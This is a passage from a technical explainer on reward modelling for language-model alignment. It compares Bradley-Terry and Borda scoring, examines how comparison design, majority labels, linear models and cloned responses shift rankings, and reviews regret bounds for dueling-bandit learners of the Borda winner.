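| Reward | β | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores | 1 | 47.8% | 31.5% | 20.7% |
| Borda scores | 1 | 38.4% | 33.1% | 28.5% |
| Bradley-Terry scores | 0.1 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
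| Borda scores | 0.1 | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |

The Borda scores have a weaker effect because they are closer together. In this example, lowering β from 0.1 to about 0.036 would compensate exactly, since both sets of scores are evenly spaced. With more responses, usually no single β does this, because Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, while Bradley-Terry scores are unbounded and spread out at the extremes. Against a large pool of equally good opponents, a response that wins 50% of its comparisons has a Bradley-Terry score of 0 relative to the pool, one that wins 90% has 2.2, and one that wins 99% has 4.6. The step from 90% to 99% adds slightly more than the step from 50% to 90%, so Bradley-Terry training strongly favours responses that almost nobody rejects over responses that most people like.

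When all the scores are equal, as in the symmetric cycle, the ideal solution leaves the assistant unchanged. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect real training to behave differently, because one response will get a slightly higher score by chance and training will then favour it. A small β magnifies this difference, as it does any error in the scores. A stronger penalty (a larger β) reduces the effect by keeping the assistant close to its starting model, but that model may not reflect people's preferences either.

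In the ideal case, then, replacing the Bradley-Terry model with direct estimates of the Borda scores would not change the ranking of the responses. It would change the scale of the rewards, which the developer could partly offset by adjusting β. The developer would also lose the model's predictions for individual pairs, since Borda scores of 0.65 for A and 0.50 for C do not determine how often A beats C. That would be little loss in the three-response example, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts the wrong winner between A and C.

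## When does a trained reward model stop matching the Borda ranking?

Developers rarely meet the conditions under which a Bradley-Terry model ranks by Borda score. They compare some pairs more often than others, sometimes keep only the majority's choice, and train one network to score every response even though most responses get only a single vote. Each of these practices can change the ranking. Estimating Borda scores directly would make reweighting easy, but developers would still need to generalise from sparse data, which is the hardest of these problems.

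### Unequal comparisons

In the three-response example, suppose the judges' preferences stay the same but the developer compares A with C eight times as often as each of the other pairs. The fitted scores become about 0 for C, −0.26 for A and −0.75 for B, so C now ranks first.

The reason lies in the condition that the fitted scores satisfy. If n(a,b) is the number of comparisons between a and b, then for every response a

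Σ n(a,b) · [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a,b)] = 0

where the sum runs over the opponents b. The model's errors on each response must still cancel, but each error now counts in proportion to the number of comparisons. With equal counts, all three errors were 20 points. With eight times as many comparisons between A and C, a small error on that pair balances a large one elsewhere.

| Pair | Predicted | True | Error |
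|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 62% | 90% | −28 points |
| A beats C | 43.5% | 40% | +3.5 points |
| C beats B | 68% | 40% | +28 points |

C overtakes A once the developer compares the two more than 2.5 times as often as the other pairs. The number of comparisons per pair affects the ranking here because the judges' preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can fit. If judges followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, one set of scores would make every bracket zero, and with unlimited data these numbers would not matter.

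The new ranking is still a Borda ranking, but against a different pool of opponents. The developer would get the same mix of pairs by drawing both responses independently from a pool in which A and C are each eight times as common as B. Against opponents from that pool, the Borda scores are 0.54 for C, 0.48 for A and 0.36 for B. With four or more responses, often no pool would produce the developer's mix of pairs. Each response then faces a different mix of opponents, so the proof of the equivalence no longer applies, because it assumes that all responses face the same mix.

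Some common ways of collecting data avoid this problem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which the model being trained writes two random responses to each prompt. The two are drawn independently, so each response's opponent is just another sample from that model. Other developers, as Halpern and colleagues note, ask a judge to rank several responses and then split the ranking into pairs. This covers every pair in the set equally. The risk is greater when a developer chooses pairs deliberately, for instance by matching responses that an earlier reward model scored similarly.

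Ranking responses by win rate would not help, because it gives the same order as the fitted scores in the example: C wins 58% of its comparisons, A 46% and B 35%. Win rates can even do worse than the Bradley-Terry model when each response is compared only with others of similar quality. Good and bad responses then all win about half the time, whereas a Bradley-Terry model can still link them through a chain of comparisons. Giving each A–C vote one eighth of the weight of the others restores the original ranking under either method, provided that judges have compared every pair at least sometimes.

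### Majority labels

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority votes as noise. Every comparison probability in the training data is then 0 or 1, so a response's average win rate becomes the share of majority contests it wins, which is its score under the Copeland rule. In the three-response example, this rule produces a three-way tie.

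Training a reward model on individual votes gives the Borda ranking. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward-model training in general to computing Copeland winners, but that comparison fits training on majority labels, not on individual votes.

How much the labels distort the ranking depends on how many judges vote on each comparison. If a fresh panel of three judges votes each time, the majority prefers A to B 97% of the time, B to C 65% of the time and C to A 65% of the time. Averaged over many panels, A still leads C by 0.16, about the same as its true Borda lead of 0.15. With panels of 101 judges, the lead shrinks to about 0.01, because the majority vote of a larger panel shows more reliably which side most judges prefer but carries less information about the size of that majority.

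*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single judge labels each comparison. With one vote per pair, the recorded vote share is always 0 or 1, so the vote is the recorded majority, which may differ from the majority in the population. A single vote is also an unbiased sample of p(a,b), so a response's win rate against many different opponents, each decided by one judge, still approximates its Borda score.

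A developer who thinks majorities should decide may prefer the Copeland rule, since it always puts a Condorcet winner first when there is one. Borda scores depend on the size of each majority, which can't be recovered from a record that shows only who won, so a developer who wants them has to keep the individual votes.

### When one formula scores every response

So far we have assumed that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes its scores from shared parameters, so raising one response's score also changes the scores of others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can rank response A below response B even though every judge prefers A.

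The analysis assumes a reward model that is linear in fixed features. The model describes each response by a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. This is roughly what happens when a developer freezes a language model and trains only the last layer. A small example with two features, length and accuracy, shows how such a model can stop matching the Borda ranking.

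| Response | Length (hundreds of words) | Accuracy (points) | Borda score | Fitted linear score, relative to W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 0 |
| **X** | 1 | 7 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| **Y** | 10 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| **Z** | 11 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.28 |

Three quarters of the judges like long responses and the rest like short ones. Both groups also value accuracy, but a point of accuracy matters a tenth as much as a hundred-word difference in length. From best to worst, the first group ranks the responses Z, Y, X, W and the second ranks them X, W, Y, Z. Everyone prefers X to W because X is as long as W and more accurate.

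With all six pairs weighted equally, Bradley-Terry training gives length a weight of about +0.10 per hundred words and accuracy a weight of about −0.04 per point, even though every judge values accuracy. X therefore scores below W.

The other pairs cause this. The same 75% majority prefers Y to W and Z to Y, although Y is 900 words longer than W and Z is only 100 words longer than Y. Fitting a 75% majority requires a reward gap of about 1.10 in each case. If length alone produced the first gap, each hundred words would add 0.12, and Z would lead Y by only 0.12. But Z is also six points less accurate than Y, so penalizing accuracy widens that gap. The comparison of X with W pushes the accuracy weight in the opposite direction, but it has less influence because the two differ by only one point of accuracy.

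Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe the general mechanism as a limit on the total separation between scores. When judges disagree, the loss penalizes a large gap between two scores, because some votes will always contradict it. The model therefore uses most of its limited separation for differences that are large or frequent in the data.

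The theorem of Ge and colleagues covers a wide range of training losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) found an incorrect value in the published proof, but they note that the theorem holds once the value is corrected.

In principle, more flexible models have the same problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can also fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. The number of responses their polynomial construction needs rises with the degree, from 4 for degree one to 112 for degree ten. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore fit any particular small set of responses correctly, but an assistant can write far more responses than any model has parameters. Hollender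 and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers.

These proofs show that a reversal can happen, but not how often. Complete agreement is also rare among large groups of people. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant when the "judges" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a response can easily be better on all of them. Nasipuri and colleagues offer some evidence from real data. They trained a linear reward model with a method designed to reduce violations of unanimous and majority preferences. On a dataset with separate labels for each judge, their model produced 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry model. That total includes majority violations, so we can't tell from it how many unanimous preferences the Bradley-Terry model reversed.

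Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects unanimity if at least two judges differ and the feature differences between compared responses have the same length and point in all directions equally often. Covering all directions equally is not enough if the lengths differ. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling the differences inside the loss, which puts X back above W in the example above. Covering all directions equally is harder and may require new comparisons.

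Switching to Borda scores would not fix the example. A least-squares fit of the four Borda scores to the same two features also gives accuracy a negative weight, about −0.012 per point. It therefore also ranks W above X, even though X's true Borda score is 0.50 and W's is 0.17. The error arises because no linear formula with these features can reproduce all four scores.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that guarantees unanimity. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that a linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins (the highest Copeland score). Because the rule uses Copeland scores, its ranking may not match the Borda ranking even where a linear reward could represent it.

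### One comparison per response

Chatbot Arena has enough votes to estimate a separate score for each model. Sun and colleagues cite about 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. That is too few to estimate N separate scores, which takes on the order of N log N random comparisons.

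A response that appears in only one comparison has an observed win rate of either 0% or 100%, which is a poor estimate of its Borda score. Any method therefore has to combine evidence from similar responses, and its ranking depends on which responses it treats as similar. Sun and colleagues prove that the predictions of a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss approach the true comparison probabilities as data accumulate. Their proof assumes that a smooth underlying reward generates those probabilities through the Bradley-Terry formula, so it doesn't cover preferences that contain cycles.

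Sun and colleagues also question whether the formula is necessary. To pick the best of several responses, a developer needs only the right order, and any increasing transformation of the scores preserves that order. They call getting the order right "order consistency" and propose a simpler way to pursue it. They split each comparison into two separate records, one response labelled "won" and the other "lost", and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and the response. The log-odds of winning then serve as the reward.

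This classifier in effect estimates the Borda score directly, because it learns how often a response beats a randomly drawn opponent. In the three-response example, with unlimited data and uniform pairs, it would score A at 0.62, C at 0 and B at −0.62. The Bradley-Terry scores are in the same order but slightly closer together.

Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry reward models in more than 12,000 training runs, using six small language models and two Anthropic datasets. An existing reward model, with errors added to its labels, replaced the human judges. They tested each trained reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 responses and measuring how much the existing model's score improved. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were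 wrong.

The simulated judges all shared one underlying scale, so the experiments contained random errors but no real disagreement and no cycles. The results show that a Borda-style estimator can cope well with noisy, sparse data, but they don't show that it handles conflicting preferences better. Choosing the best of 500 also tests only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning with a penalty depends on both their order and their sizes.

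In the same experiments, comparing responses to different prompts improved the reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were very similar. All responses to a given prompt are then compared with the same wider pool of responses, so the classifier still ranks them by a Borda score, but the score is defined against that pool. Human judges may find these comparisons harder than the simulated judge did, since they have to decide, for example, whether a good recipe is better than a good piece of legal advice.

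Order consistency also assumes that there is a correct order to find. Sun and colleagues measure it by how often the model's ranking agrees with judges' choices. In the three-response example, their classifier would learn the Borda order, but a different order agrees with the judges more often. So when preferences form a cycle, the classifier can fail to maximize order consistency, the goal it was designed for, even with unlimited data.

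## Does the Borda winner depend on which responses are compared?

Yes, every pool of responses has a Borda winner, but changing the pool can change the winner even if no judge changes their mind. This matters for language models because they often write the same answer many times in slightly different words. Developers can give these near-copies less weight, but they first have to decide which responses count as near-copies.

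### Copies can change the winner

Suppose the pool in the three-response example contains A, B and five identical copies of C. Each response now has six opponents, and any two copies of C are even with each other. The Borda scores are

A: (0.9 + 5 × 0.4) / 6 = 0.483

B: (0.1 + 5 × 0.6) / 6 = 0.517

C: (0.6 + 0.4 + 4 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.500

B used to come last and now wins, although 90% of judges still prefer A to B. The ranking changes because A and B are now compared mostly with copies of C, which beats A but loses to B. With n copies of C, the scores are (0.9 + 0.4n) / (n + 1) for A, (0.1 + 0.6n) / (n + 1) for B, and exactly 0.5 for each copy of C.

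| Copies of C | A | B | Each C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.483 | 0.517 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.424 | 0.576 | 0.500 |

All three responses tie with four copies of C, and B wins with five or more. Copying A five times instead would make C the winner, and copying B only strengthens A, so a developer could make any of the three win by choosing which one to duplicate. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to uniformly drawn pairs from each pool would change its ranking in the same way.

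Drawing opponents at random from a language model has the same effect as adding copies to a list, because the answers the model gives more often count more in the Borda scores. In the example, B ranks above A whenever C makes up more than two thirds of the draws.

*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) defines a weighted Borda score, which allows any weighting of the opponents. If a Condorcet winner exists and gets all the weight, it has the highest score, because no other response beats it more than half the time. The Borda and Condorcet winners can therefore differ only because they are measured against different opponents.

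Suk and Agarwal also study preferences where one response does at least as well as any other against every opponent. That response wins however the opponents are weighted. No weaker condition would guarantee this, because all the weight could fall on a single opponent. The condition holds if judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but it fails in the three-response example, where C does best against A, A does best against B, and B does best against C.

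### Why language models produce clones

A clone is a response nearly identical to another in the pool. Halpern and colleagues expect clones whenever a language model generates the responses, because such models concentrate their probability on a few kinds of answer. The same answer appears with different wording, order or length, and the number of versions depends partly on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses.

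In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how repetitive models are by drawing 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and comparing the responses' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Mixing models may not add much variety, since the average similarity between different models' responses was still 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

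Some of this similarity arises only because the responses answer the same prompt. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared prompt does not explain all of the repetition.

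Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that models can heavily favour one idea. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. If C had a share that large in the three-response example, and A and B split the rest, B would win. But time was one of the least diverse of their twelve topics, and two river metaphors are not necessarily clones, because judges may clearly prefer one of them.

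Evidence from elections is more reassuring. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) tested four voting rules, including Borda, on several election datasets. Each rule met a weak form of clone independence for more than 90% of pairs of candidates. But elections rarely contain dozens of versions of one candidate, while a language model can easily generate dozens of versions of one response. Developers can also enter minor variants of one model on leaderboards, as *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) points out.

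### Giving crowded answers less weight

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, set out what a reward model should do when a clone joins the pool. Let r be the fitted scores before the developer adds a new response x′, and r′ the scores afterwards. For any pool and any tolerance δ > 0, there should be a distance ε > 0 such that, if x′ lies within ε of an existing response x, then

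|r′(x) − r′(x′)| ≤ δ, and |r′(z) − r(z)| ≤ δ for every response z already in the pool

A close enough copy of a response should get almost the same score as the original and barely change any other score. This requirement applies only when the data show the true comparison probabilities, because otherwise a copy can add useful evidence.

Standard Bradley-Terry training fails this test. Procaccia and colleagues prove it with three responses whose majority preferences form a cycle. Their Borda scores are initially 0.545, 0.50 and 0.455. Adding one exact copy of the last-placed response changes the first two scores to 0.513 and 0.547, so the second response becomes the winner. A single copy is enough here because the first response's original lead was small.

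Merging exact copies of a response before training solves the problem for those copies. Near-copies are harder, because any similarity cut-off would merge some pairs but not others that are almost as similar.

Procaccia and colleagues instead weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool. In their example, responses at three corners of a unit square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third response is added at (0.9, 1), the copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the third response drops to 0.025. Together they weigh 0.42, not far from the 0.375 that the third response had before, and the other two weights fall only slightly.

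Training then minimises a loss that multiplies each comparison by the weights w of its two responses:

− Σ w(a) · w(b) · p(a,b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(a) · r(a)²

The last term is a small penalty of strength λ that keeps the scores finite. The fitted scores rank the responses by their Borda scores under the same weights. So a response's rank still depends on which opponents it is compared with, but each kind of opponent's share of the weight now depends on the layout of the response space instead of the number of copies.

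In the three-response example, suppose A, B and the group of five C's each cover a third of the space. The weighted scores are then 0.60 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.40 for B, which restores the original order.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on text. A language model wrote short descriptions of Paris focused on food, art or romance, and then played three types of judge with different tastes. In a second dataset, they added descriptions focused on restaurants, a near-clone of food. This changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under standard training, while the scores stayed roughly the same under weighted training. They designed this case to show the problem, so it isn't evidence of how often clones change the result in practice.

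### What the weights take for granted

The weights depend on an embedding and a distance measure, and distance must reflect what judges care about. The proof assumes that a judge's opinion changes only gradually as a response moves through the embedding space. But two medical answers that differ by one digit in a dose could lie very close together even though judges strongly prefer one of them.

An embedding can also give similar vectors to two responses with different ideas, as Schaeffer and colleagues found. The weights may then be too low for both, as if they were versions of one answer. Developers have many measures to choose from. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses 25 to compare the responses of 18 models.

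The developer must also decide what counts as the space of possible responses. For the descriptions of Paris, Procaccia and colleagues used a cube in the embedding space, and they report similar results with other choices. Large parts of such a cube may not correspond to anything a person or a model would write. An unusual response far from the others can have a large region to itself, which gives it a lot of influence over how the others rank.

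These choices can reverse the result. In the three-response example, B wins again if the C's cover more than two thirds of the space and A covers less than a sixth. Halpern and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds only relative to a fixed geometry. The developer doesn't need to find every duplicate, but still has to decide when two responses are close.

### The independence objection

Voting theorists object more generally that under the Borda rule, the ranking of two options can depend on a third. In the clone example, adding copies of C put B above A, even though nobody's opinion of A and B had changed. This violates the economist Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

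The usual reason for Arrow's condition is to prevent spoilers, candidates who change the result by splitting another candidate's support. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that the condition is stricter than this purpose requires. He gives an example in which 55% of voters rank y first, x second and z third, and the other 45% rank x first, z second and y third. Candidate x has the higher Borda score, 0.725 against 0.55 for y. If the 45% move z below y, y's score rises to 0.775 and y overtakes x, although no voter has changed the order of x and y.

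Maskin defends this change because the position of z is evidence of how strongly a voter prefers x to y. A voter who places z between x and y probably sees a larger difference between them than one who places z below both. Maskin assumes that nothing distinguishes the options before anyone sees them, so every assignment of a voter's ratings to the options is equally likely. Whatever the three ratings are, x and y are further apart when z is between them. If the ratings are 9, 6 and 2, for example, x and y differ by 7 when z is in the middle but by only 3 when z is at the bottom.

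Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition. The overall ranking of x and y must stay the same if every voter keeps them in the same order, with the same number of options between them. The Borda rule satisfies this because each voter's contribution to the points difference between x and y depends only on that order and that number. Maskin proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies this condition and several others that nearly all voting rules meet, such as treating all voters alike and all options alike.

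The proof assumes a continuum of voters, but the later paper *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) covers finite electorates by adding a condition that limits how much the result can change when voters' preferences change slightly. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a similar result for four or more candidates. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) shows that with only three candidates, other rules can satisfy the weaker independence condition.

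The result also depends on how one weakens Arrow's condition. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) weaken it differently and arrive at a different voting method.

### Do sampled responses reveal strength of preference?

Maskin's argument applies to some sampled responses but not to clones. Suppose 70 judges rank F over G over H, and 30 rank G over H over F. The 70 judges place F one position above G, and the 30 place G two positions above F, so F leads G by 70 points to 60. Adding a clone of H widens the gap to three positions for the 30 judges and doesn't change it for the 70, so G now leads F by 90 points to 70.

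To see whether this change is justified, suppose each judge's ratings of independently written responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lowest, middle and highest of a judge's three ratings are then 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on average. The 70 judges who prefer F rate it higher than G by a total of 70 × 0.25 = 17.5, and the other 30 rate it lower by a total of 30 × 0.5 = 15, so F is better overall.

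Suppose we add a fourth response that is not a copy of H, and every judge ranks it just below H. On average, a judge's four ratings are then 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Choosing F over G now gains 70 × 0.2 = 14 and loses 30 × 0.6 = 18, so G is better and the Borda rule correctly switches to G. If the fourth response is a copy of H, it adds no information about the judges' ratings, so F is still better, but the Borda rule switches to G anyway.

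Maskin's condition cannot separate these cases because it depends only on how many options are ranked between F and G, not on what those options are. His protection against spoilers doesn't cover the copy either, because the copy changes the result by widening the gap between F and G, not by taking first-place votes from either. Random draws from a model do meet his assumption before anyone reads them, since nothing yet distinguishes one draw from another, but the assumption fails once the developer can see that two of them are the same.

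With many random draws from a model, the gap a consistent judge puts between two responses becomes the share of the model's output that the judge ranks between them. If the model keeps repeating one mediocre answer, the gap therefore exaggerates the judge's preference for any response ranked above that answer over any ranked below it. Maskin's voters rank a fixed list of candidates, but here the measure of preference strength changes whenever the model does, including during training if the opponents come from the assistant being trained.

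The weighted loss can correct the example. If F and G each cover a third of the response space and the two copies of H together cover the remaining third, F scores 0.63 and G scores 0.60. But Maskin's theorem does not cover the weighted rule, because the rule no longer treats all options alike and its result depends on which responses lie between F and G. A developer can still justify the weights by strength of preference, but only if distances in the embedding match differences that judges care about.

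## How much regret must a learner of the Borda winner incur?

The developer's choice of responses and their weights fixes the Borda scores, but the developer still has to learn those scores from comparisons, and every weak response that users see adds to the regret. With K responses and T rounds, even the best possible learner's worst-case regret grows in proportion to K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. In an ordinary bandit problem, it grows only as about √(KT). Learning the Borda winner incurs more regret because the learner may have to compare good responses with bad ones to tell the good ones apart.

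### Why random opponents are expensive

Let i* be the Borda winner, and let i_t and j_t be the two responses that the learner compares in round t. The Borda regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = Σ [2 · Borda(i*) − Borda(i_t) − Borda(j_t)]

where the sum runs over the rounds. In the three-response example, comparing A with C costs 0.15, A with B costs 0.30, and B with C costs 0.45, so a randomly chosen pair costs 0.30 on average. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, use half this sum, which halves every total but leaves the rates of growth the same.

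A learner that only has to name the winner faces an easier problem, because only the number of comparisons matters. Comparing a response with a random opponent is like playing a slot machine that pays out with probability equal to the response's Borda score, so any method for finding the best of K slot machines also finds the Borda winner. Wu and colleagues report that earlier researchers considered the task trivial for this reason. In the three-response example, 200 comparisons for each response would usually be enough, since A's lead of 0.15 over C would then be about three times the typical sampling error.

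Those 600 comparisons would add about 180 to the regret, at 0.30 each. The larger problem is that a standard bandit algorithm with this trick would keep using random opponents after it had found the winner. The average Borda score in a pool is always one half, because every win for one response is a loss for another, so a random opponent scores Borda(i*) − 0.5 below the winner on average. In the example, this adds 0.15 to the regret per round if the learner draws opponents from all three responses. Over a million rounds, the regret would reach 150,000 even if the learner always picked A as the first response.

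This extra regret arises only because the measure counts both responses. Busa-Fekete and colleagues argue that it should, since the learner chooses both. Wu and colleagues note that standard algorithms would achieve regret of about √T if only the first response counted. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) uses weak regret, which counts only the better of the two responses, and proves a bound of about √(KT log K) even when preferences change over time. Under that measure, a learner can keep the response it currently estimates to be best in one position and try random opponents in the other without adding to its regret. Weak regret would suit a product whose users can easily ignore the worse response.

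### Exploring, then committing

The simplest way for the learner to stop incurring regret from random opponents is to compare random pairs only until its estimates are good enough, and then compare the apparent winner with itself for all the remaining rounds.

How long should it explore? The error in a win rate shrinks like 1/√n after n comparisons, so estimating one Borda score to within e takes about 1/e² comparisons, and estimating all K takes about K/e². Each of these has a constant average cost. The response that the learner then commits to may fall short of the true winner by about e, which costs up to eT over the remaining rounds. Ignoring constants, the total is

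K/e² + eT

More exploration makes e smaller, which raises the first term and lowers the second. The two are equal when e = (K/T)^(1/3), and each is then K^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

With 8 responses and 1,000,000 rounds, the best e is 0.02. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 20,000, or 0.02 per round. At the ordinary bandit rate of √(KT), it would be about 2,800, or 0.003 per round. Halving the average regret per round takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times for an ordinary bandit.

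The constants matter at this scale. Saha and colleagues prove an upper bound of 6 · (K log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) on their halved regret, using an algorithm described below. For 8 responses and a million rounds, the bound on the full sum is about 306,000, or 0.31 per round, which is roughly the regret of random comparisons in the three-response example. The 0.02 figure is useful for comparing rates, but the proven bound is much weaker.

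There is also a small chance that the learner makes a bad choice after exploring. The usual remedy, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain, is to explore until the chance of a wrong choice is below 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. A mistake can last at most T rounds, so it then adds only a constant to the expected regret. The learner has to know T in advance to set this threshold.

### Why no learner can do better

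In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner that drops weak options as soon as it recognises them does better than one that explores and then commits. Its later exploration involves only options close to the best, so it adds very little regret. Saha and colleagues construct a hard case to prove that this can fail for Borda scores.

Half the responses are good and half are bad. Any two good responses tie, any two bad ones tie, and a good response beats a bad one with probability 0.9. One good response, unknown to the learner, instead beats bad ones with probability 0.9 + e. The good responses have Borda scores of about 0.7 and the bad ones about 0.3. The special response scores about e/2 higher than the other good ones.

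A comparison between two good responses, or between two bad ones, is a fair coin toss regardless of which response is the Borda winner, so its result doesn't help to identify the winner. Only a comparison between a good response and a bad one can help, and each one adds about 0.4 to the regret. Even a learner that is told at the start which responses are bad may have to keep using them in comparisons.

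Telling 0.9 from 0.9 + e takes on the order of 1/e² comparisons for each good response, so the search incurs regret on the order of K/e². A learner that stops early will probably commit to the wrong response and lose on the order of e in every later round. Any learner's regret is therefore at least on the order of the smaller of K/e² and eT. Setting e to (K/T)^(1/3) makes both equal to K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), which matches the rate for exploring and then committing.

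The table shows how the difficulty depends on the winner's lead, again with 8 responses and a million rounds and ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Winner's lead | Borda regret in the hard case | Ordinary bandit regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 3,200 | 160 |
| 0.02 | 20,000 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 800 |
| 0.003 | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Regret is highest when the winner's lead is neither large nor tiny, because a large lead is quick to find and missing a tiny one adds little regret. When the winner leads by Δ, Saha and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is at most about (K/Δ²) · log(KT), without needing to know Δ. An ordinary bandit's regret grows only like K/Δ. The algorithm compares random pairs, keeps a confidence interval for each Borda score, and commits to a response once its interval lies entirely above all the others. Dropping weak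 responses earlier would not help, because the learner would still need them as opponents.

The difficulty arises only with three or more responses. When there are two, comparing them incurs no more regret than the gap between them. Saha and colleagues prove the lower bound for four or more responses and remark that almost the same proof works for three.

The hard case contains no preference cycle. It is hard because two responses can tie with each other and still do differently against a third. The Bradley-Terry formula rules this out, because responses that tie have equal scores and must do equally well against every opponent. Comparisons among good responses are then informative, so a learner can stop using bad ones. Wu and colleagues point out that if judges follow the formula and each response's score is a weighted sum of d known features, an existing algorithm achieves regret of about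 d√T. The slower rate therefore results from not assuming the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer who makes that assumption can learn faster, but loses the guarantee if the assumption is wrong.

### Using features when the pool is large

The factor K^(1/3) is only 2 for 8 responses, but it is 100 for a million. A learner with that many options has to use what it learns from one comparison to predict others. Wu and colleagues let it do so by assuming that every pair of options i and j has a known list of d numbers, φ(i,j), and that

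p(i,j) = μ(φ(i,j) · θ)

Here θ is an unknown list of d weights, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results, and μ is a known increasing function such as the logistic function.

This model resembles a Bradley-Terry model, but its features describe pairs of options, so it can represent cycles. Suppose a single feature equals 1 for the pairs (A,B), (B,C) and (C,A), and −1 for the reversed pairs. If the feature has any positive weight, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

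Features make the problem smaller but don't remove its basic difficulty. Wu and colleagues construct a hard case with 2^d good options and 2^d bad ones. Each good option has its own code of d plus and minus signs, and the learner has to discover a hidden code of the same length. A good option beats a bad one with probability 3/4, plus a small amount for every sign that matches the hidden code and minus the same amount for every sign that doesn't. Good options tie with each other, so only comparisons with bad options reveal anything about the code, and each of these adds at least 0.25 to the regret. When T is greater than 4d², for any learner there is a case of this kind where the regret is at least on the order of d^(2/3) · T^(2/3).

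Their main algorithm, BETC-GLM, explores and then commits, but chooses its comparisons more carefully:

1. It compares some random pairs, so that the data contain information about every feature.
2. It calculates how often to compare each pair so that its least certain prediction will be as precise as possible. Statisticians call this a G-optimal design.
3. It makes those comparisons and finds the weights θ that make the results most probable.
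4. It uses the weights to predict p(i,j) for every pair, and averages the predictions to get each option's Borda score.
5. It compares the option with the highest estimated score with itself for all the remaining rounds.

The design in the second step chooses comparisons so that about d/e² of them are enough to predict every pair to within roughly e, ignoring logarithmic factors. Random comparisons without features would take K/e². Regret is then about d^(2/3) · T^(2/3), which matches the lower bound, or (d log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) if the number of options is not exponentially large in d. With six features and a million options, the factor in front of T^(2/3) falls from 100 without features to about 4.4.

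The guarantee holds only if the features determine the preferences through the known function μ. The features must also vary in every direction, and μ must not become flat, because a flat curve makes different weights hard to tell apart.

*GL-LowPopArt* (2025) uses a different structure, in which a few underlying factors generate the whole table of preferences. This too can reduce the dependence on the number of features, but the paper's algorithm also explores and then commits, and its regret bound still grows like T^(2/3).

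### When preferences change

A learner that has committed to one option can't notice that preferences have changed. Saha and colleagues therefore propose Dueling-EXP3, which adapts a standard method called exponential weights. It never commits completely:

1. It starts by giving every option the same probability.
2. In each round it draws two options independently from its current probabilities and compares them.
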